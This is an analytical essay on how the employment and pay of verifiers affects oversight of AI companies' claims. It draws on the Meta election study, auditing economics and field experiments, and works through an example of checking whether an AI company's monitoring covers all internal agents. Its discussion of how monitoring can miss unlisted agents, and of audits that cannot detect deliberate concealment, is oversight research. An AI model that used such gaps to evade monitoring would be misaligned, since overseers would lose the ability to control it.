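# Who employs the engineers who check an AI company's claims

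## What an oversight body checks and who its engineers can work for

AI companies make many claims about their own systems, such as that a model refuses to help with certain crimes or that the company logs every action its models take. An oversight body is an organisation outside the company, public or private, that checks such claims or the company's conduct more broadly. A board of lawyers and retired officials can do part of that job by reading documents, but checking a technical claim requires a verifier, a person or team who can read the code, run the tests and judge the results. The company, the oversight body or a third party may pay the verifiers, and who pays them affects both what they find and what they report.

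In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) agreed with a group of academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. The project was academic research with no regulatory force, but the working relations were much the same as in oversight. It is also unusually well documented, because an observer sat in on its meetings for three years. Under the terms announced in Facebook (2020), the 17 outside academics would take no money from the company, while its own researchers on the project stayed on its payroll. Two of the academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, picked the other 15. Facebook could read papers before publication and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not reject them. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, one of the resulting papers, states that its lead authors kept final discretion over everything in it.

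The academics never held the raw data. Michael Wagner, the University of Wisconsin professor whom Facebook had invited as independent observer, explained why to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Scholars who work with platforms often become temporary employees, which gives them access to the data. These scholars wanted no financial tie, so they did not get that access. *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a post from CITAP, the research centre of one participant, reports that Meta employees ran the analyses on raw user data. The work was divided less sharply in at least one paper. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that Meta wrote the code that prepared the raw data, the academics reviewed and approved that code, and both teams analysed the output.

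Wagner attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews, then published his findings in *Science* in 2023. He found the studies rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model, because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta. The company could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it ruled out experiments with new product designs. Its staff also guided the order of work. The first papers published were those Meta's researchers had expected to show the smallest effects, though Wagner acknowledged that they were also the quickest to finish.

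Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. In one episode that fits this description, academics asked Meta for data on who follows whom and were refused. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

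A bigger problem surfaced a year later with one of the project's experiments, which Andrew Guess and colleagues had run from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They compared Facebook's usual ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one and found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the ranking during the experiment, to hold down false stories about voter fraud, and that Guess's paper did not report them. Using a different Meta dataset, they estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by around 24% over the period.

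By a rough calculation, if the emergency changes caused that whole fall and it applied throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed would have carried about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less. The true correction could be smaller or larger, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, the changes arrived partway through, and a surge of election falsehoods may have masked some of their effect. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, adds that Facebook withdrew some of the measures on 30 November and in early December, so the comparison feed probably shifted more than once. Jackson co-wrote a leaked congressional memo that describes 12 of the 63 measures. The full list, with dates, is still not public, though according to the memo the House committee investigating the January 6th attack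 had it.

Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Wagner gave Thorp a slightly different account, saying that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Guess and colleagues replied that their results had always been about the feed as it was at the time, and that their conclusions hold. Thorp thought no correction was warranted, according to the news report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

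This can go wrong without anyone lying. The academics had final say over the analysis plan and the text, but what they were measuring still changed during the study.

### One claim, followed through a check

Suppose an AI company says, "Our monitoring covers all internal AI agents." An agent is an AI model that acts on computer systems by itself, for instance by editing code or launching jobs, and internal agents are those used inside the company. Monitoring means that software or people read records of what the agents do and raise an alert when something looks wrong.

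The choice of test depends on the word "all". The company has a list of its agents, and its monitoring may well cover every agent on that list. An engineer would want a second list, built from places where any agent leaves traces: the scheduler that allots computing time, the register of access keys, and the network records. A script that a researcher started under a personal key will show up there but perhaps not on the company's list. If 2% of agents run unmonitored, a random sample of 100 from all agents will include at least one of them about 87% of the time. A sample from the company's list will never include one if the list leaves them out. The 2004 edition of an engineering standard for checking software (IEEE, 2005) has verifiers ask whether the test inputs fairly represent all possible inputs, including rare and invalid ones. An overseer with no engineers will struggle to ask that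 and has to trust that the company's list is complete.

The verifier then needs access to the scheduler records. The company may refuse to hand them over because they expose secrets or customer data, and that may be true. An engineer can suggest an alternative, such as running the query on the company's own machine and taking away only the counts. Without an engineer, the overseer cannot suggest this or tell a justified refusal from an excuse, and is in the same position as the academics were with the network data. *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* observes that researchers in other industries can often generate their own data, whereas only the platforms hold platform data. Similarly, only the AI company holds the records of its internal agents.

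To run a test, the verifier might have an agent attempt something forbidden but harmless and wait for the alert. Often a company engineer will type the commands while the overseer watches. The Meta academics worked partly this way, over shared screens. The IEEE standard calls this test witnessing. The witness checks that the test follows the written procedure, watches the results being recorded and, after a failure, looks for temporary patches left in place. The standard also describes certifying results by confirming, among other things, that the tests are repeatable and ran under configuration control, which means a record of which version of the system was running and what changed. A full record would have shown the break-glass changes. Someone who cannot read the commands can attest that a test took place, but has to trust that the system tested is the one that runs on ordinary days and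 that nobody tightened it for the visit.

Test results usually need interpretation. For example, 100 planted actions might produce 96 alerts, and the company might explain that the agents behind the other four were in a sealed environment with no outside connection, so its claim didn't apply to them. A verifier would test whether the environment was sealed, and would check whether the 96 alerts reached a person and whether that took minutes or days. An overseer without technical expertise could only accept the explanation or reject it on a hunch.

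Someone must also decide what to report. The same check could be reported as "monitoring covers all internal agents", "monitoring covers all agents on the main platform" or "monitoring missed 4 of 100 test actions". If the company asks to delete a passage on security grounds, an overseer who does not understand the passage must trust that it held a secret and not the main finding. Control over the text also does not extend to how the company describes the findings in public. When the first election papers appeared, Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said they added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his reading, and Wagner told Hendrix that some of Clegg's claims went beyond what the papers show.

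### Five ways to employ the verifier

A company and its overseer can arrange the verifier's employment in roughly five ways. A delegated employee works for the company, but the regulator authorises them to make findings on its behalf. A secondee is on loan from one employer to another, and either stays on the first employer's payroll or expects to return. The most important case here is a company engineer on loan to the oversight body. Contractors are outside organisations that carry out a particular check, and the company may pay them directly or through a common fund. In-house staff work for the oversight body. The table gives the usual form of each arrangement, though contracts and statutes vary.

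| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects | Who directs the work | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated employee | The company | The company nominates; the regulator approves the person or the scheme | Company managers, under the regulator's rules | The regulator, working from findings that company employees wrote |
| Secondee | The lending employer, sometimes with repayment from the host | Both employers, by agreement | The oversight body | The oversight body |
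| Company-paid contractor | The company | The company | The company sets the scope; the contractor runs the tests | Whoever the contract names; the company often has a right of review and sometimes a veto |
| Contractor paid from a common fund | Several companies, or companies and the state, through the fund | The fund's managers or the oversight body | The fund's managers or the oversight body | Usually the oversight body |
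| In-house staff | The oversight body, from taxes or from compulsory fees on companies | The oversight body | The oversight body | The oversight body, within the law on secrets |

Some bodies fit more than one row. A fund can have a single payer. Meta, for example, finances its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, through a trust. Almost anyone could pay embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

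The election study fits none of the rows neatly. Meta paid for the project, but not for the academics' time, and the academics had the final say on methods and text. They look well protected in terms of who selects, directs and publishes, but they depended on company staff for the data and for news of changes to the system. Access is separate from employment, and any of the five kinds of verifier can have a lot of it or very little. Access did conflict with independence from Meta in one respect, because the usual way to reach the raw data was to take a temporary job there. A legal right to the records would remove that trade-off, but only some oversight bodies have one.

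### Three kinds of independence

Engineers have defined what makes a check independent, mostly for software whose failure would be expensive or deadly. Their reference is IEEE 1012, a standard from the engineers' professional association IEEE. The current edition (IEEE, 2024) covers systems, software and hardware. It distinguishes verification, which means checking whether the product of a development step meets that step's requirements, from validation, which means checking whether the product serves its intended use and its users' needs.

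Either kind of check can be more or less independent of the developers. A chapter on the subject from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, defines independence as the verifying team's freedom to work without interference or restraint. It calls independence the most misunderstood feature of such work. *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, from Malaysia's government digital agency, Jabatan Digital Negara, follows the 2012 edition of IEEE 1012 and calls for technical, managerial and financial independence, both in fact and in perception.

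Technical independence means that the people checking the system did not build it and that they form their own view of the problem instead of borrowing the developers'. Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from the developers decides what to examine, by which methods and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the budget, so the developers cannot use money to steer or stop the work.

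Suppose an AI company hires an outside firm to test the monitoring claim. The firm's engineers are first-rate and had no part in building the monitoring, so the firm has technical independence. It lacks managerial independence, because its contract limits the test to agents on the main platform and requires the company's sign-off before publication. It also lacks financial independence, because the company decides whether to hire it again next year, yet it can truthfully call itself a third party.

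*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, argues that formal independence rules are not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling the same client other services, and cooling-off periods before staff move between auditor and company, all borrowed from older forms of auditing. It also notes that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in frontier AI companies. An engineer with shares in the audited company has a financial interest in a favourable result even if a government pays their salary, so any check on who pays the engineers has to cover shareholdings as well as wages.

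A public agency with its own budget and full control of its reports is financially and managerially independent from the day it opens. But if it has hired no engineers, it has only the company's list of agents to work from.

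## How pay and skill decide what a clean report is worth

When an oversight body receives a report that lists no defects, the system may have none, the verifier may have missed them, or the verifier may have found some and left them out. The report looks the same in every case. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, quotes a definition that covers both missing defects and omitting them. DeAngelo proposed it for financial audits in 1981, defining audit quality as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it.

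The detection rate, d, is the share of real defects that the verifier finds. The suppression rate, s, is the share of found defects that the verifier does not report. The effective detection rate, d(1 − s), is the share of real defects that the overseer hears about. A team that finds 80% of defects and hides half of what it finds has an effective rate of 40%.

### Why a company might reward silence

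Economists usually analyse suppression with a three-party model from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, article 1986). A principal wants to know what an agent is doing but cannot see it, so the principal hires a supervisor who can. In AI oversight, the principal would be the overseer, the agent would be the company and the supervisor would be the verifier. Tirole's example is a factory where a worker makes parts and the owner cannot tell which are faulty. A production engineer counts the bad parts in a sample of fixed size and reports the number, but can forge the evidence to report fewer.

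If the owner can see every payment among the owner, engineer and worker, honest reports cost very little. The owner pays the engineer a fixed wage regardless of the report, so the engineer has no reason to lie, and the owner can cut the worker's pay when the count is high. But an honest count now costs the worker money, so the worker gains by offering the engineer part of that money for a lower count. If the owner cannot see such side payments and learns about quality only from the engineer's report, the reports become worthless, and the owner would do better to hire no engineer. Tirole notes that this is an extreme case. When the owner later observes something correlated with true quality, the engineer's pay can depend on it, which again gives the engineer a reason to be strict.

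Tirole expects most hidden rewards to be something other than cash. For an AI evaluator, the likely ones are a renewed contract, continued access to the company's models, or a job. He also argues that these hidden deals are easier to sustain in long relationships. He thinks this helps explain why consulting firms exist and why governments keep corps of civil servants who rotate between posts. Part of his evidence comes from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and were a poor source of information about their own shops.

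A company would pay a verifier to stay silent only up to the amount the report would cost it. If news of a defect would delay a launch and lose the company $10 million, it is better off paying the verifier any smaller amount to hide the defect. To prevent such a deal, the overseer has to make reporting worth more to the verifier than the company's best offer, either with a bonus for reporting or a penalty for silence.

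Heavier fines on the company can backfire. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) shows that raising a manager's punishment also raises the bribe he may offer the auditor, so preventing collusion costs more. Bonuses for verifiers are also expensive. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) points out that the overseer cannot tell an honest auditor from a dishonest one, and so has to reward both for turning down a bribe. Tolerating some collusion saves that money but weakens deterrence.

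The 1993 paper also compares internal auditors, who are free in the model but may collude, with external auditors, who must be paid but don't collude. The best contract may include random external audits. An overseer could similarly use back-checks, in which someone else repeats a random selection of the verifier's tests.

A company can also reward a verifier for not looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to deals in which the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor. An AI company could get a similar result with a contract that covers only its main platform. The verifier then has no findings to hide, so the payment lowers d and leaves s at zero.

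### An invented example

In this invented example, a contractor finds a serious defect in an AI company's monitoring. Reporting it raises the chance of losing $500,000 of future work by 40 percentage points, an expected cost of $200,000. Staying silent carries a 5% chance of being found out and penalized $1 million, an expected cost of $50,000. A contractor who thinks only about money will therefore stay silent.

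Now suppose an engineer on the overseer's own staff finds the same defect. Her salary doesn't depend on what she reports, but she may hope to work for the company one day. If reporting gives her a 10% chance of losing a future job there worth $300,000, it costs her $30,000 in expectation. If silence puts her career and pension at the same risk as the contractor's, it costs her $50,000, so she does better to report, but only by $20,000. If the job were worth more than $500,000 to her, she would do better to keep quiet, so a public salary alone doesn't ensure that she reports.

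Back-checks can change the contractor's decision too. If they raise the chance of discovery from 5% to 25%, staying silent costs the contractor $250,000 and reporting costs $200,000. The two costs are equal at a 20% chance of discovery. But the company decides how much future work to offer. If it offers $700,000 instead of $500,000, reporting costs $280,000 and the contractor is again better off staying silent, so an overseer that relies on back-checks also has to watch the size of the contracts. Economists have since tried back-checks on pollution auditors in India.

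### What a pass tells the overseer

Suppose an honest team examines 1,000 claims by AI companies, 20% of which are false because the system has a defect. If the team detects 80% of the defects, it reports 160 of the 200 and passes the other 840 claims. Of those 840, 40 are false, so a claim that passes still has a 4.8% chance of being false.

If the same team hides half of the defects it finds, it reports 80 and passes 920 claims, 120 of them defective. The chance that a passed claim is false rises to 13.0%. An honest team that finds only 40% of defects produces the same numbers.

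In general, let p be the share of claims that are defective before the check, and assume the verifier never reports a defect that isn't there. A defective claim passes with probability 1 − d(1 − s), so defective passes make up p(1 − d(1 − s)) of all claims. Passes of every kind make up 1 − p·d(1 − s), since the only claims that fail are those with a reported defect. Dividing the first by the second gives

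P(defect | pass) = p(1 − d(1 − s)) / (1 − p·d(1 − s))

| Verifier, with p = 20% | d | s | Effective detection rate | Chance that a passed claim is defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 0% | – | 0% | 20.0% |
| Skilled and honest | 80% | 0% | 80% | 4.8% |
| Skilled, hides a quarter | 80% | 25% | 60% | 9.1% |
| Skilled, hides half | 80% | 50% | 40% | 13.0% |
| Honest, less skilled | 40% | 0% | 40% | 13.0% |

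An overseer that replaces a skilled contractor with its own staff trades skill for independence. It gains only if the staff's detection rate is higher than d(1 − s), the share of problems the contractor both finds and reports. If the contractor finds 80% of problems and hides a quarter of those, the staff would have to find more than 60%.

The last two teams in the table are equal by the formula, but they leave defects out of their reports for different reasons. The team that hides half knows about 80 defects that it has not reported. It may have told the company, which may have fixed some of them. But if the team loses more by reporting more serious defects, those 80 will include a large share of the worst ones. The honest team will miss whatever is hardest to find, which may or may not be serious. Training and better access would help the honest team but wouldn't make the other team report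 what it hides. The overseer can't tell from the reports alone which team it has.

The value of d also varies a lot between kinds of defect. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance and what auditors can detect at each. At the lowest, which usually takes a few weeks, they can catch dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests, but not undisclosed systems or deliberate concealment. For those last two, d is close to zero, so by the formula a pass barely lowers the chance of a defect from 20%. Higher levels need more access and cost more. The proposal estimates, with very high uncertainty, that the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000, the second $1 million or more, and the top two several million dollars a year. At the third level, the proposal already requires someone other than the audited company to pay.

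Detection also drops when the verifier has the same blind spots as the company. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed audit protocol for AI agents, warns of this for AI auditors that share a model with the system they audit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company's checks and the auditor each miss 20% of defects. If the misses are independent, 4% of defects get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. The auditor then catches 40% of the defects that survived the company's checks instead of 80%, with no loss of skill or honesty. Human engineers who trained at the company could have a similar problem. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), a paper on who should do such audits, raises the related problem that auditors from a company's technical teams may end up judging controls they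 recently helped design.

The value of p matters as much as the verifier does. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the opinions of US financial auditors are extraordinarily accurate, even though the head of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, had called a 46% rate of deficient inspections "unacceptably high". These can both be true if serious errors are rare. If only 3% of companies had serious errors in their accounts, an auditor who approved every set unread would be right 97% of the time, and one with an effective detection rate of 80% would be right about 99.4% of the time. High accuracy is good for investors, but when defects are rare it is weak evidence about d or s. The accuracy figure also counts only the errors that eventually came to light. Nobody has a comparable figure for p in AI companies' safety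 claims, so a record of correct passes there would be hard to interpret.

### Paying for skill

Tirole's fixed wage removes the reason to lie, but his model takes the supervisor's effort as given. In practice, the overseer also has to give verifiers a reason to become good at finding defects. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) simulates a market in which governments license private regulators to check AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in better tools and staff. Those that don't invest catch nothing, by assumption. A flat fee per company pays both kinds the same, so the regulators that don't invest earn more because their costs are lower.

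Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught is unstable in their model, because companies can see how good their regulator is before they decide how safe to be. If the regulators are good, the companies behave, which leaves few bounties to collect. Regulators then have less reason to keep investing, and companies can go back to cutting corners.

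This result is theoretical and depends heavily on the assumption that companies can observe a regulator's skill. Still, it shows that p is not constant, because a company that expects the verifier to find and report defects has more reason to prevent them. Raising d(1 − s) can therefore lower p as well. The result also shows that a government that hires private verifiers still needs its own engineers to discover what those verifiers missed.

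### Bias without dishonesty

So far the verifier has known about the defect and weighed whether to mention it. But Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that most auditors who slant their conclusions don't realise it, a process they call "moral seduction". They wrote after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, two large American companies whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts.

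Pay affects judgment partly through selective perception. People with a stake in a conclusion focus on the evidence for it and judge the evidence against it more harshly, and experiments have found that professionals do this too. In the monitoring test described earlier, a contractor hoping for renewal may sincerely believe the company's explanation that the four missed actions came from a sealed environment, and never check it.

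Bias can be worse when the task is to approve someone else's work. Moore and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. Financial auditors mostly approve or reject accounts that the client has drawn up, and Moore and colleagues recommend that auditors make their own assessments instead. An AI evaluator could do the equivalent by running its own tests before reading the company's results.

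Small concessions can also build up. Moore and colleagues describe an auditor who lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, auditor and client are working together on a cover-up. Moore and colleagues offer this sequence as a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts. If it is right, s can start near zero and rise over a long engagement without the auditor ever deciding to be corrupt.

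The best evidence that the bias is sincere comes from laboratory research. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared people's public statements with their private judgments. Affiliation with an interested party shifted both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. This suggests that they believed their own biased assessments.

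It was less clear how much this mattered in real audits. The 2006 paper concedes that there was only indirect evidence that a client's power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality, and that studies disagreed about whether consulting fees bias auditors. A critic, Nelson, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Nelson had a fair point about the data, but waiting for more also suited the audit firms, which were making money under the existing rules.

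If bias is the main problem, penalties for concealment will do less than the invented example suggests. A contractor who believes there is no defect has nothing to conceal, so a 25% chance of discovery won't worry them. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, a submission to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, criticises regulators for treating the problem as intentional corruption that moral appeals or sanctions could solve. In the formula, a defect that the verifier has explained away counts as one never found, so bias lowers d. A back-check would still reveal the defect, because the second tester compares the report with the system and doesn't need to know why the first tester got it wrong.

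### What the model leaves out

Many engineers would report a serious defect even if it cost them money, because they care about their work or about the people the system could harm. Organisations can build on this motivation by having respected specialists review their colleagues' decisions. Arthur Andersen had a unit for this, the Professional Standards Group, but according to Moore and colleagues, the firm's top management overruled its recommendations on Enron.

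Liability and reputation could also keep a contractor honest. Suppose exposure would cost the contractor in the example its other clients too, raising the total loss from $1 million to $5 million. At a 5% chance of discovery, the expected cost of silence is now $250,000, and reporting is cheaper even without back-checks. Some economists expect larger audit firms to resist pressure better because they have more clients to lose, though Moore and colleagues found the research inconclusive. They also note that a firm and its staff face different incentives. The partner in charge of one big account may lose their career if the client leaves, while the damage from a scandal is uncertain, years away and shared with the whole firm. The value of a reputation for strictness also depends on who chooses the verifier. Investors and insurers should want a strict one, but an AI company picking its own may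 prefer a lenient one.

Finally, some companies about to release a model want to hear of a flaw before customers or attackers find it, and may rehire the contractor that found it. In the example, if reporting raised the chance of losing the work by less than 0.1 instead of 0.4, the contractor would do better to report even with a 5% chance of discovery. But such a company may still not want the overseer to hear of the flaw. A contractor could then give the company's engineers the full list of defects and the overseer a shorter one without losing work.

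## What experiments show when the payer changes

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission a private audit every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and sends the readings to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), to test what would happen if the factory neither chose nor paid the auditor.

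The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

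The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The 240 control plants went on hiring their own auditors. The researchers assigned each of the other 233 a randomly chosen auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of research money. Engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the readings by repeating them on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audit this class of plant, so they had no clients there to please. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

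Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of control plants, giving the researchers independent readings for both groups. The control auditors had mostly reported numbers just under the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors at the control plants overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The overstatement at the treatment plants was 23 points (81%) smaller. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and reweighting the sample to account for them reduces the difference to 19 points.

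The published averages also give a rough estimate of d(1 − s), the share of violations reported to the regulator, if the colleges' readings were right and auditors erred only in the plants' favour.

| | Plant hires and pays its auditor | Random assignment, central pay and back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
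| Share of violations reported, d(1 − s) | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a reading reported as compliant was over the limit | 34% | 8% |

Skill doesn't explain the difference, because many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its readings were 18 points less likely to show compliance at treatment plants than at control plants. The result is less certain when they compare the readings with the back-checks, which cover far fewer plants (p = 0.12). Still, firms that could measure pollution accurately often seem to have chosen not to when the plant was the customer. The data don't fully separate auditors who skipped measurements, which lowers d, from auditors who altered them, which raises s.

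The plants with assigned auditors also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants. A few very dirty control plants account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

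The reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when a plant's pollution was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit. Better reports therefore changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

### How much of this was the payer?

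We can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from the new payer, because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the fixed fee and back-checks as one package. They had too few plants to test the parts separately. They also give sensible but untested reasons to doubt that some parts would do much alone. If a central fund paid but plants still chose, an auditor could still win work through a reputation for leniency. If the regulator assigned auditors but let the fee fall below the cost of sampling, auditors would have to skimp on measurements. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant.

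The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. During the first year, reported pollution at the treatment plants drifted downwards, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control plants. There is no obvious reason for the plants to have suddenly become dirtier, so it is more likely that the auditors became more honest.

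The researchers didn't randomise the bonus. It started at the same time for every auditor at a treatment plant, so any other change at those plants that winter could have had the same effect. The pool of auditors did change, from 18 firms working at treatment plants in the first year to 27 in the second.

Back-checks may also help when the plant still chooses and pays its auditor. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently been back-checked became more accurate at control plants. Duflo and colleagues think the firms had realised that someone might check them there too. They call this evidence tentative, but it matters for an overseer that can't change who pays the auditor and could still fund some repeat tests.

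The package didn't end false reporting. For airborne particles, auditors at plants in the treatment group still reported 39% of readings just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14% in that range. Plants in both groups knew the date of the audit in advance, so they could run their pollution controls harder that day. Two years may be too short to see how people adapt, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if the scheme had continued.

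Pollution is also unusually easy to back-check. A college can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. An AI company may have changed its monitoring system several times by then, so a second tester would need a saved copy of the version the first one tested.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution, though they describe both figures as far from definitive. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers later promoted the findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

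### When only the bill moves

A simpler change of payer took place in credit ratings. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Its rival Moody's had done the same four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

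While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. In an earlier summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The higher ratings lowered issuers' interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved issuers $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, changes in the economy are unlikely to explain the rise.

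The rise in ratings was also confined to the bonds where S&P had most reason to please the issuer. These were bonds likely to bring higher fees and bonds from weaker borrowers, who had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had simply changed its methods in 1974, its ratings should have risen for other bonds as well.

The evidence comes from one agency, S&P, which switched once, half a century ago. Moody's charged issuers throughout the period, so the comparison shows that S&P's ratings moved towards Moody's, but not which agency had been right. A higher rating may even have been better informed, since an issuer that pays an agency has a closer relationship with it and may share more confidential information. Some evidence supports this. After agencies switched to charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors, and their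 more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits.

The two explanations are compatible. Access to private information raises d, while dependence on the issuer's fees raises s or biases judgment. The academics in the Facebook election study faced a similar trade-off between access and independence.

*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which people rating companies on behalf of investors leaned towards their clients' positions. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a skewed rating. The findings are preliminary, but they suggest that changing who pays may introduce a different bias.

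Researchers still disagree about how much harm issuer fees do. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that the critics' case holds only if agencies' fear of losing their reputation or facing regulatory penalties is too weak to keep them honest.

### Factories that pay for their own inspections

Large brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for problems such as child labour, blocked fire exits and underpayment. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Sometimes the brand paid for the audit, and sometimes the factory or its agent did.

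The average audit reported 6.5 violations. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported about 8% fewer, a difference of 0.6 violations. The analysis compares each factory with itself over time, so fixed differences between factories, such as size or country, can't explain the gap. Since all the auditors worked for the same company, differences between auditing companies can't explain it either.

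The payer was only a control variable here. Short and colleagues were mainly interested in the auditors themselves, and several of their results are about as large as the payer's effect:

| Compared with an otherwise similar audit | Change in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
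| The best-trained member has taken one more training course | 0.14 more per audit |
| The team is all women, instead of all men | about 6% more |
| The team is mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |

By these estimates, four or five extra training courses are associated with about the same increase in reported violations as having the brand pay instead of the factory. The courses taught specific skills, such as spotting manipulated payrolls. Having someone with a graduate degree on the team made no clear difference. Teams with longer-serving auditors reported more violations, though each additional year added less.

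Short and colleagues adjusted for how many times each factory had been audited, so the repeat-visit result is separate from the general fall in violations as factories fix problems. The researchers suggest that returning auditors look where they looked last time and come to see things as the managers do. Several auditing firms told the researchers that sending the same auditors back saved time and money because those auditors already knew the site. An AI overseer that rotates its engineers would have to pay for newcomers to learn each company's systems.

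The study's main weakness is that it counts reported violations, with no back-checks to show how many there really were. It also didn't randomise who paid. Brands usually decided that, and interviews suggested that their choice didn't depend on a factory's record, but the audits could still have differed in other ways that affected how many violations were reported.

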